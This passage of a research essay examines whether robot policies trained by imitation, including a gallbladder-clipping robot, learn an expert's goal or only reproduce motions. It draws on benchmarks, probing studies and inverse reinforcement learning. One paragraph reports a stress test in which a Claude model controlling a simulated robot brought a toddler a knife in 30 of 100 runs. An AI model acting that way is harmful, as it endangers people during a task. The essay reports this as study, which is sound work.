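Changing the scene is a different test, because the goal stays the same but the motion may have to change. The table gives success rates on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which covers seven kinds of change. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ come from a later comparison in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces another team's results.

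| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Object layout | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, with varied training data | – | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
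| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.0 | 84.6 |

The layout figures combine two changes with different effects. Adding irrelevant objects hardly affected five of the policies, including $\pi_0$, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the object usually was. Zhou and colleagues support this with runs in which the gripper went to the object's old location. In their tests, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still had some success up to about 0.4.

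The camera results are weaker evidence about whether the robot pursues the goal. Moving the camera changes neither the goal nor the motion the robot needs, so a robot that pursued the goal but misjudged the bowl's position would also fail.

The results with varied training data give the broad-data view some support. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered scenes and trained the policy further on them. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent from a new starting pose. None of the benchmark's seven changes requires a new outcome, so it can't show whether the extra data made the policy pursue the goal.

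RIPT-VLA had further training with reinforcement learning, yet it scored about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. This gives less support to the view that practice teaches a robot to pursue the goal. Practicing for a reward doesn't teach that if the memorized motion earns the reward every time, so the practice scenes have to vary enough for that motion to fail.

### Heavier objects

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) examines whether policies adapt to an object's physical properties. It first looks inside seven VLAs for information about twelve properties, including mass, fragility, material and price.

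The method is a linear probe. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, records its internal signals as it processes an object, and fits a weighted sum of those signals to predict the property. For mass, the probe compares two objects, $i$ and $j$, and predicts that $i$ is heavier if

$$w^\top (x_i - x_j) + b > 0,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the recorded signals, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and offset. The test uses objects that played no part in the fitting, and guessing gives 50 percent. With signals taken from the words that name the object, probes for mass averaged about 69 percent. Those for price averaged 80 percent.

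A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but the policy may not use it. For example, the probes could read an object's price more easily than its mass, although price has no bearing on how to lift the object. In the cup and bowl experiments, probes could still identify the task from the visual signals after scrubbing, even though those signals no longer controlled the robot. A poor result is also inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Xu's labels add some uncertainty because they came from GPT-4.1's comparisons of object names, which agreed with measured masses about 84 percent of the time.

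Training on robot data did little to strengthen this knowledge. Mass and fragility were harder to read from the VLAs' word signals than from those of the vision-language models they came from, by 8 and 10 percentage points respectively. Mass became 8 points easier to read from the image signals.

For the second part, Xu gave six VLAs heavier objects in 23 simulated tasks, with 20 runs per task and condition. In 13 tasks, the container was closed, and only the instruction revealed the change. For example, a milk carton weighed 308.9 grams instead of 31.7, and the instruction called it full. In the other ten tasks, the image showed coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl.

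Xu compared the first ten commands after the gripper closed, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_{OO} + \bar d_{XX}\right)}.$$

$R$ is the average difference in commands between runs with the original object and runs with the changed one, divided by the average difference between runs within the same condition. If $R$ is about 1, changing the object affected the commands no more than repeating the task would. Most values were close to 1, so most policies lifted the heavier object the same way as the original.

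Three models were exceptions, but none adapted to the mass. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the object's name changed, even when the instruction described the container as empty. $\pi_0$-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when shown a full mug or bowl, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

Every policy succeeded less often with the heavier objects, but the extra mass may not be the main reason. SmolVLA dropped from 71 to 12 percent when the instruction described a full container, but rewording the name alone lowered its success nearly as much. The added mass lowered success by at most 8 points for any policy compared with the containers called empty. In the tasks with visible contents, $\pi_0$-FAST fell from 93 to 74 percent and $\pi_{0.5}$ from 90 to 77 percent. No condition showed the contents without the added mass, so the unfamiliar image may have caused part of the drop.

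The comparison of the lifts is better evidence, though it tests only whether the policy prepares for a heavy object. A robot that doesn't prepare could still pursue the goal by reacting when a mug began to slip. LIBERO also gives every object the same density, so nothing in its training would teach a policy to lift a full mug differently from an empty one. Xu suspects a similar problem in real demonstrations, because operators can often use one style of movement for many objects and still succeed. In surgery, inflamed tissue tears more easily than healthy tissue, but if the operators always pulled gently enough for both, the recordings would not show that the difference matters.

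### Policies that follow new instructions

Tsagkas and colleagues separated what to do from where to do it. In one of their four setups, a real robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimeters, from 16 demonstrations of each. They then asked it to rotate the banana. Each run could earn one point each for handling the right object, using the right skill and completing the task.

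$\pi_{0.5}$ earned 95.8 percent of the points on familiar object-skill pairs and 38.2 percent on new ones. A robot that always chose the right object but used the wrong skill would earn 33.3 percent, and $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly made this mistake. When told to rotate the banana, for example, it tended to move it back instead. This happened because both objects were on the table in the demonstrations, so the policy needed the instruction to choose between them, but each object was always paired with the same skill, so it could ignore the rest of the instruction.

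The w²VLA model had a success rate of 95.1 percent on familiar pairs of objects and skills and 91.7 percent on new ones. It receives the names of the object and the skill separately. A vision-language model, which stays unchanged during training, compares the object's name with each part of the image to map where the object is. The policy uses first this map and then the skill's name to determine the movement. During training, the system hides the detailed visual features half the time so that the policy can't infer the skill from the object's appearance. In one setup, the success rate on new pairs was 94.4 percent with this hiding and 58.3 percent without it.

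The demonstrations taught a skill that the robot could apply to other objects, including some it had never seen. This is good evidence that copying can do more than reproduce whole recorded performances. But a skill such as "rotate" still mostly describes a motion. When new objects had very different shapes, the robot performed the right skill but completed the task less often, because those shapes required a different path. The design also depends on a fixed camera. On LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera lowered its success rate from 88.6 to 9.8 percent, even though the simulator supplied the objects' positions in the image.

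For instructions with several steps, Tsagkas and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to direct the policy. Asked to clear a table and put the produce on a blue plate, Gemini listed the banana, carrot and pepper separately and chose a skill for each step. This approach handles the kind of combined instruction that the policies in LIBERO-PRO failed to follow, but the order of the steps comes from the planner, and only the movements come from the demonstrations.

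Google DeepMind uses a similar division of labor. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's most capable VLA to date, and *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. At Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot succeeded 96 percent of the time at picking metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line required and placing them in the matching containers. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the whole task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

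This is an impressive result outside the laboratory, and the range of tasks makes it unlikely that the model is just replaying a few memorized motions. But it doesn't test whether the robot is pursuing the goal. According to 宋, the company hasn't disclosed the number of trials, and the robot had a few weeks of further training for the factory job. A better measure would be the success rate when the required order changed unexpectedly or a bracket was missing from its bin.

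### Goals that come from language

A robot might also get its goal from a language model that has never seen a demonstration of the task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, which changed the room, the layout and details of the task, such as the melody in the piano task or the position in the chess task.

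GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing the melody, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Repeating the movements from practice would usually fail in these tasks, because the required result had changed. The models apparently got the goal from the instruction and their general knowledge, and used practice to learn how to move the robot. They did much worse at loading a dishwasher, with only five dishes ending up in the rack in 90 episodes across all the models, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

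These models have roughly the opposite weakness to many VLAs, since they can work out the goal but often can't perform the motion. Another simulated contest shows the same pattern. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models outscored dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. At general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four scored below a dedicated policy called Paimon. In one test, a language model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. A demonstration would have shown where to hold the pot without a verbal description.

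The gap in motor skill may close quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a robot-control index in which language models held the top two places in November 2026, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, although most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remained unsolved. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Demonstrations could train that controller, as they trained the lower policy in the gallbladder robot.

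A robot that knows a goal in words may still fail to act on it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team attributes such failures largely to models misunderstanding their surroundings. They designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't predict everyday behavior, but the result weakens the idea that adding a language model is enough to give a robot the right goal.

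For the gallbladder robot, the equivalent of a new melody would be a clip that goes on in the right place but doesn't lock. Engineers could train an upper policy on recordings in which every clip locks, then test it with some clips that stay around the tube but have a visibly open latch. In other trials, a language model would replace the upper policy, with no demonstrations and only the instruction that both tubes must stay closed. The same lower policy would carry out the movements in both cases. If the trained upper policy had the robot replace the open clip, it would have learned something about the purpose of clipping from the recordings. If only the language model did so, the goal would have come from language and the motion from the expert. If neither did, the robot would need an explicit check that the clip had locked.

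## Whether an expert's goal can be inferred from behavior

The robots that came closest to pursuing a goal in these tests got it from an instruction. On the goal view, a robot could instead infer the goal from the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by searching for a reward function that would make the expert's behavior a good choice.

In symbols, a reward function $R$ qualifies if the expert's policy $\pi^\star$ earns at least as much under it as any other policy $\pi$ would:

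$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi^\star\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

A reward of zero in every situation is consistent with any expert's behavior, because every policy then ties for best. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, the one that separates it most clearly from the alternatives. That reward may not be the one the expert had in mind.

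### Rewards as probabilities

The inequality also requires a flawless expert, since a single wasted movement would disqualify the true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that people choose better trajectories more often:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, and $f_\tau$ is a list of numbers that describe it, called features, such as the distance the instrument traveled and whether the clip ended up on the duct. The list $\theta$ contains one weight for each feature. The product $\theta^\top f_\tau$ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the trajectory's total reward. $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta^\top f_\tau}$ over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards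 are equally likely. A trajectory with one more unit of reward is 2.7 times as likely, and one with three more units is 20 times as likely. (If actions have uncertain results, the formula also includes the probabilities of those results.)

To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction

$$\tilde{f} - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f_\tau,$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the average of the features over the demonstrations. If the surgeon's instrument stays farther from the artery than the current weights predict, the weight on that distance goes up. The adjustment stops when the predicted averages match the demonstrated ones. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it would make every trajectory equally likely.

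The expected reward is the weights times the average features, so a robot that matches the expert's averages gets the same expected reward as the expert under any weights, including the true ones. It can therefore perform as well as the expert without having found the expert's goal, as long as it works in the same conditions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that the inferred reward doesn't have to match what the demonstrator wanted if engineers use it only to improve imitation, but it does if they use it to find out what the demonstrator wanted.

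Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For 7,403 trips not used in training, the model predicted a route from the start and destination. Its routes shared 78.8 percent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The learned weights apply to any destination, so the reward transfers to new tasks. But the team supplied the drivers' main goal, the destination, along with 22 road features. The method only had to estimate how the drivers traded off turns, speed and types of road.

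### The left tube and the duct

In surgery, the main goal may be the uncertain part. Suppose a surgeon clips one of two tubes, and the duct lies on the left in every demonstration. Let $\theta_L$ be the reward for clipping the left tube and $\theta_D$ the reward for clipping the duct, and let clipping the other tube earn nothing. The probability that the surgeon clips the left tube is then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{\theta_L + \theta_D}}{e^{\theta_L + \theta_D} + 1}.$$

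The predicted probability of the surgeon's choice depends only on the sum of the two weights. "Clip the left tube" ($\theta_L = 4$, $\theta_D = 0$) and "clip the duct" ($\theta_L = 0$, $\theta_D = 4$) both give that choice a probability of 98.2 percent. A learner that starts with equal odds on the two explanations will therefore still have equal odds after 18,000 demonstrations.

Suppose the tubes switch places in one more demonstration, and the surgeon clips the one on the right. This choice had a probability of 98.2 percent if the goal was "clip the duct" and 1.8 percent if it was "clip the left tube". The learner's confidence that the surgeon was aiming for the duct therefore rises from 50 to 98.2 percent. This result supports the broad-data view if "broad" means varied cases rather than many cases.

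The ambiguity remains even though the cameras show where each tube lies and which one is the duct, because they don't show which of these facts the surgeon acted on. Behavior cloning has the same problem, and in practice the network picks up whichever rule is easier to learn. Inverse reinforcement learning at least allows engineers to keep both explanations. If the two point to different tubes in a new patient, the robot can stop and ask.

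A switched case can only distinguish between explanations that imply different actions in that case. If the duct is the wider tube in every specimen, including the switched ones, "clip the wider tube" still fits the demonstrations as well as before. The unusual specimens that the gallbladder team excluded could have helped distinguish these explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this point for experts whose choices are random in roughly the way Ziebart and colleagues assume. Demonstrations in one environment fit many possible rewards, but demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments resolve the ambiguity.

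### Recovering a movement nobody performed

Inferring the intended movement is easier than inferring its purpose. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, had an expert pilot fly each stunt with a remote-controlled helicopter several times. No flight was perfect, but the flaws differed from one flight to the next. An algorithm aligned the flights in time and inferred the path the pilot seemed to be aiming for. The helicopter learned to fly that path, and in all cases it flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. It performed the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs (a stunt in which the helicopter swings like a pendulum), and a complete airshow.

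The average of several flawed flights can be closer to the intended path than any one of them. If each flight misses the path by about a meter, and the errors are independent, the average of five flights misses it by about 45 centimeters. But if the pilot drifts half a meter to the left every time, the average will too, however many flights it includes.

Van den Berg and colleagues (2010), in *Superhuman Performance of Surgical Tasks by Robots Using Iterative Learning from Human-Guided Demonstrations*, applied a similar idea to two motions on surgical robots at Berkeley, a figure eight and a two-handed knot. People moved the robot's arms by hand to record the demonstrations, from which the team extracted a smooth reference path. The robot then repeated the path at gradually increasing speeds, using what it learned from each run to correct the next. It ended up moving more smoothly than the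 people who had guided it, and 7 to 10 times faster than their best runs. (A surgeon tying a knot directly would be faster than a person pushing robot arms around, so this was a modest standard to beat.)

Both systems outperformed their demonstrators, though neither needed information about what the movement was for. For an airshow this hardly matters, because the path is the goal. But a knot is supposed to hold, and a robot that followed the intended path exactly with a frayed thread would tie a correctly formed knot that failed.

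Counter-BC, the method Sagheb and Losey tested on air hockey, looks for intended actions in a similar way without aligning whole trajectories. It trains a policy $\pi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \;\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \tilde{\pi}(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s).$$

$C(s,a)$ is a sample of actions within radius $\Delta$ of the recorded action $a$, and $\tilde{\pi}$ gives the policy's probabilities for those actions, rescaled to sum to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy concentrates its probability on one action in the sample, no matter which. Neural networks tend to produce similar outputs in similar situations, so training favors actions that change smoothly from one situation to the next.

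In the air hockey experiment, each of the 20 participants steered the robot arm for two minutes. Sagheb and Losey trained policies from scratch 50 times per method, using 10 to 160 seconds of data. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than those trained with plain cloning or two other methods for imperfect teachers. In simulation, Counter-BC improved on plain cloning by 10 percent at driving through an intersection, 21 percent at moving a can and 39 percent at balancing a pole. At car racing it improved by 2,370 percent, probably because plain cloning barely got the car moving.

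These gains are consistent with recovering what the teachers meant, but the method only searches for a simple policy near what they did. In the first version of their paper, Sagheb and Losey wrote that they had proved Counter-BC can extract the desired policy. In the revised abstract, they more accurately claim that it can extract a simple policy similar to the demonstrations. If the radius is too large, the policy loses real details of the task and can do worse than plain behavior cloning.

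### Several intentions in one demonstration

Counter-BC treats variation as error, but people also act differently because they want different things at different moments. If one demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, Counter-BC will probably learn to pass on one side, which is harmless. Sagheb and Losey warn that it would also learn only one task if the demonstrators had different goals.

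*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) gives the learner a variable $x$ for the expert's current intention, such as which of several landmarks to visit next. The algorithm learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$ for acting on an intention together with a rule $\zeta(x' \mid s, x)$ for how intentions change. It starts with rough versions of both, uses them to estimate the most likely sequence of intentions behind each demonstration, retrains both on those estimates, and repeats.

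The table compares IDIL with plain cloning and with IQ-Learn, a method that ignores intentions. Higher rewards are better. In the last two columns, a variant of IDIL was given the correct intentions for 20 percent of the training demonstrations and had to identify the intentions in new ones.

| Task | Expert's reward | Plain cloning | IQ-Learn | IDIL | Intentions identified | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
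| Visit three landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | 20.6 | 93% | 33% |
| Visit five landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 83% | 20% |
| Move boxes alone | −46.8 | −200.0 | −45.7 | −45.5 | 62% | 25% |
| Move boxes with a partner | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 | 60% | 20% |

In the landmark tasks, experts in the same place may go in opposite directions because they are heading for different landmarks, and methods that ignore intentions did badly. In the box tasks, IQ-Learn did as well as the expert without representing intentions, so good performance on those tasks is no evidence that a learner has identified what the expert wanted.

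Only the task with a partner used human demonstrations, 44 for training and 22 for testing. IDIL identified the person's intention 60 percent of the time, which is far better than chance but too unreliable for deciding which tube a surgeon means to clip. IDIL also needs a complete list of possible intentions in advance. A surgical team could write one for the clipping phase, with entries such as "close the duct" and "get a better view", and under the bounded-task view, it should. But then people have supplied the possible goals, and the algorithm only selects among them.

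### Errors with a pattern

Averaging demonstrations removes people's errors only if those errors differ from one demonstration to the next. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, studied 40 passers-by in a university atrium who used a game controller to steer a robot arm. Each had up to three minutes of practice and one attempt to pick up a jar of topping and pour the topping over ice cream. Two robotics experts marked every detour in the recordings as exploration, a mistake, a pause, or a back-and-forth movement to line up the arm with its target. A third expert checked their work.

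Although 33 of the 40 people completed the task, they averaged 14.5 detours each, and detours took up about 48 percent of the recorded time. Fang and colleagues conclude that the detours follow the structure of the task rather than being random. For example, 59 percent of the mistakes happened within four seconds of a change from one subtask to the next. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were six such changes in an average of 84 seconds, so the four-second periods cover up to 57 percent of the demonstration if they count on both sides of each change. Similarly, 73 percent of the lining-up movements took place within 10 centimeters of a target, but people normally line up with a target when they are close to it.

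The effect of the controller is clearer. In 75 percent of the recorded steps in which the arm was moving, people moved it along only one axis. Someone who wants the arm to go diagonally will therefore often move it across and then down. Counter-BC would have trouble correcting this. With movements scaled to length 1, a sideways movement differs from the intended diagonal by 0.77, which is more than the largest radius Sagheb and Losey recommend, 0.5.

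Surgeons at a da Vinci console can move an instrument in all directions at once and have far more practice, so their recordings wouldn't show this particular habit, though they might show others. Some of the detours were useful, since lining up the arm made the grasp more precise. A learner that removed every detour would lose some careful movements along with the clumsy ones, and the recordings alone don't show which are which.

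### When behavior can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person with two unknowns: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, with all the associated biases and slips. The observed policy is

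$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. All of the following explanations therefore fit a surgeon who usually clips the duct and occasionally slips:

| What the surgeon wants | How the surgeon chooses actions |
|---|---|
| A closed duct | Well, with occasional slips |
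| An open duct | By picking what works against that aim, with occasional slips |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the result |
| Exactly the movements made, including the slips | Perfectly |

The switched tubes don't help here. To see why, add a number $\beta$ to the earlier formula for how reliably the surgeon acts on the reward:

$$P(\text{clip the duct}) = \frac{e^{\beta\theta_D}}{e^{\beta\theta_D} + 1}.$$

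A surgeon who wants the duct closed and acts on that wish ($\theta_D = 1$, $\beta = 4$) clips it 98.2 percent of the time, as does a surgeon who wants it open and acts against that wish ($\theta_D = -1$, $\beta = -4$). The two behave identically wherever the duct lies. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more demonstrations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

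Preferring the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to rule out the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so the surgeon who wants an open duct is almost as simple as the one who wants a closed duct. The explanations in the last two rows are among the simplest of all, because they contain little beyond the information that any explanation needs to reproduce the behavior. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were errors and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this probably makes it more complicated than the absurd ones, but this last step is a conjecture.

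Choosing the wrong one of these explanations could be disastrous. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the surgeon's behavior.

But the theorem only rules out inference from behavior alone, and observers can also rely on assumptions about the expert. Assuming that surgeons mostly act to further their aims fixes the sign of $\beta$ and rules out the possibility that the surgeon wants the duct open. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

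Infants seem able to infer a goal from failed attempts to achieve it. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with a toy, such as pulling apart a small dumbbell. The infants then pulled it apart themselves about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. They rarely did so after seeing a mechanical device make similar movements. A robot that cloned the adult's actions would learn to repeat the failure. Maximum-entropy inference could produce the opposite goal, keeping the toy in one piece. If its model of the toy implied that the adult could have pulled it apart, training would lower the weight on that outcome because it never occurred in the demonstrations.

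### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Engineers can supply the missing assumptions in several ways. Choosing the test cases takes the least effort when the competing explanations are known, as with the left tube and the duct. But it doesn't help engineers tell the expert's aims from errors, and someone has to think of an explanation before a test can rule it out.

Corrections reveal confusions that nobody anticipated. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyzes a robot that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the robot surprises the person by acting worse than the person would have, the person demonstrates what to do. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. This is close to the practice view. In surgery, the robot would have to announce its plan before acting, so that the surgeon could correct it before it made a cut. A correction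 is also behavior, so the robot can learn from it only by assuming that people step in when things are going badly and not, say, when they are impatient.

A surgeon can also state the goal. The robot must still assume that the surgeon means what they say, but this is a very safe assumption in an operating room. The difficulty is that an instruction like "close the duct" doesn't specify how much pulling on the tissue is acceptable. Demonstrations are a good way to learn such trade-offs, as they were for the taxi drivers' turns.

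Modeling how people depart from perfect choice helps with those trade-offs. Skalse and Abate review methods that account for people's impatience and their attitudes to risk. Suppose a surgeon spends 10 seconds on an extra clip that lowers the risk of a leak from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the surgeon weighs risks exactly, avoiding a leak must be worth at least 2,000 seconds (10/0.005). If the surgeon reacts to small risks as though they were four times as large, the same choice implies a minimum of only 500 seconds. A robot that used the wrong model could predict this choice correctly and still misjudge the value of avoiding a leak by a factor of four.

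No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so we need to know how much a small error matters. Skalse and Abate derive conditions for which errors each standard model can tolerate. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging for narrow surgical tasks, where people can study how surgeons err.

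An experiment modeled on Meltzoff's could test how far such inference goes. Surgeons would clip ducts on artificial gallbladders using clips that don't lock, and engineers would end each recording at the first failed clip, so that no robot saw a closed duct or a second attempt. One robot would clone the movements. Another would infer a reward using a model of surgeons' errors fitted on other tasks. A third would clone the movements and also be told that the duct must stay shut. Each robot would then clip ducts in new positions, using a mixture of good and faulty clips. If the robot with the inferred reward replaced faulty clips until the duct was closed, the goal could be inferred from behavior and a general model of human error. If only the robot with the instruction did so, someone would have to state the goal. If neither of these robots did, engineers would have to build a check for a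 closed duct into the system.

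## Whether surgical judgment is passed on

A robot that has learned the duct must stay shut still has to decide whether the tube in front of it is the duct and whether it can see well enough to clip it. Sometimes it should stop and call a surgeon. On the broad-data view, a robot can learn such decisions from demonstrations that include them.

The recordings used to train the gallbladder robot SRT-H contain very few decisions by surgeons. Hansen and colleagues recorded research assistants, one of whom supplied about 94 percent of the demonstrations. A Reuters report carried by Medical Brief says the robot makes independent decisions, and it wrongly identifies the people operating on pig cadavers in the training videos as surgeons.

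### What people decided before each recording

The team dissected each specimen to the critical view of safety before recording anything. The table lists this and other decisions that a surgeon would normally make during the operation.

| Decision | How the project settled it | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the anatomy safe to clip? | The team excluded about 10 percent of specimens, for example where the artery branched or crossed the duct | Only specimens with two separable tubes |
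| Is the dissection complete? | The team finished it beforehand | Only finished views |
| How should the tissue hang, and where should the camera point? | The team found a good position and then kept the third arm and endoscope still | One fixed arrangement per session |
| Which tube comes first? | The protocol put the left tube first | Left, then right |
| How many clips, and where? | The protocol called for three per tube, in set places | The same pattern every time |
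| When should the next step begin? | The operator started and stopped each recording with a foot pedal | Separate tasks, mostly without the transitions |
| Did the clip hold? | Most repetitions used clips that couldn't latch | Almost no evidence either way |

The team even chose when the robot should pull on the gallbladder. From the ninth specimen on, they moved this step from the first clipping task to the grasping task because they wanted the trained robot to be safer and more successful.

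SRT-H's upper policy learned two modest forms of judgment from these recordings: choosing the next task and deciding when a movement needs correcting. But a policy can't learn from them to recognize an unfinished dissection, because they contain no examples of one.

These were sensible choices for a project testing whether a robot could carry out a long sequence of surgical steps. Excluding unusual anatomy, for instance, kept the 17 tasks comparable across specimens. Hansen and colleagues list the restriction to one phase of the operation as a limitation.

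Because of the repetition, the dataset is smaller for learning judgment than it looks. The roughly 18,300 demonstrations come from 34 gallbladders, or about 540 per gallbladder. Each repetition adds some information about movement, but all 540 show the same anatomy. If a dangerous variant occurs in one gallbladder in 100, a random sample of 34 would contain no example of it 71 percent of the time. Including the specimens the team excluded would have added only about four gallbladders.

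### What surgeons' judgment consists of

Research on surgeons suggests that the decisions missing from the recordings are important. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way and colleagues (2003) traced most of the injuries they studied to misperception rather than poor technique. Typically, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, for the cystic duct. The surgeon then clipped and cut the wrong duct, often without noticing anything unusual.

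This complicates any attempt to learn judgment by copying surgeons. A surgeon who is confidently wrong makes the same smooth movements as one who is right, so the recording would look like a good demonstration until the injury was discovered. A robot with perfect technique would be no safer in this respect, since technique wasn't the main problem.

The surgeon and expertise researcher Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues described another part of judgment in *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007). Experts do much of an operation almost automatically, but switch to deliberate, effortful attention when the situation calls for it. They plan some of these switches in advance and recognize the need for others during the operation.

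On a recording, slowing down may look like a pause or a few small, hesitant movements. Engineers have good reasons to remove such passages. Hansen and colleagues trimmed segments they considered uninformative from the beginning and end of each recording, and the winning team at the REAL-I Challenge discarded its longest recordings. Trimming probably didn't harm the gallbladder project, because an operator placing the same clip for the twentieth time has little to decide. In a real operation, however, the surgeon may use the seconds before the first clip to check the anatomy once more.

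Asking surgeons to explain what they do helps only partly. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) compared experts' own accounts of a procedure with the fuller list of steps that structured interviews brought out. The experts had left out many steps, including many decisions. The usual explanation is that long practice makes decisions automatic, so experts no longer notice making them.

### Whether the decisions could be recorded

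To see why cases of stopping matter, suppose engineers give a policy an extra output, $q(o)$, for the probability that it stops when it observes $o$. If the expert stopped in $k$ of $n$ recordings with that observation, the training objective for this output is

$$k \log q(o) + (n-k)\log\left(1-q(o)\right),$$

which is highest at $q(o) = k/n$. In the gallbladder recordings, $k$ is always zero, so training would push the probability of stopping toward zero everywhere. A stop button is no use to a policy whose teachers never pressed it.

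Recordings of whole operations would be much better, because every frame in which the surgeon is still dissecting is an unstaged example of not clipping yet. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a public collection of recordings from the Versius surgical robot that covers 99 gallbladder removals in people. The collection includes the positions of both hand controllers, so it preserves the surgeon's movements as well as images of the operation.

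This is encouraging for the broad-data view, but the decision to start clipping occurs only once or twice per patient. Ninety-nine operations provide on the order of 100 examples of a surgeon judging the view good enough. There is also a 37 percent chance that they would include no case of a variant found in one in 100 patients. The recordings show when the surgeon moved on, but not why. One surgeon may have waited for a clearer view of the duct, and another for a colleague to adjust the camera.

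Annotation can supply some of the reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review by Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), describes networks that judge each criterion of the critical view from still images, and systems that score the view almost in real time. These scores correlate with expert judgment. But the experts who label the images don't always agree, and models trained at one hospital can perform worse at another.

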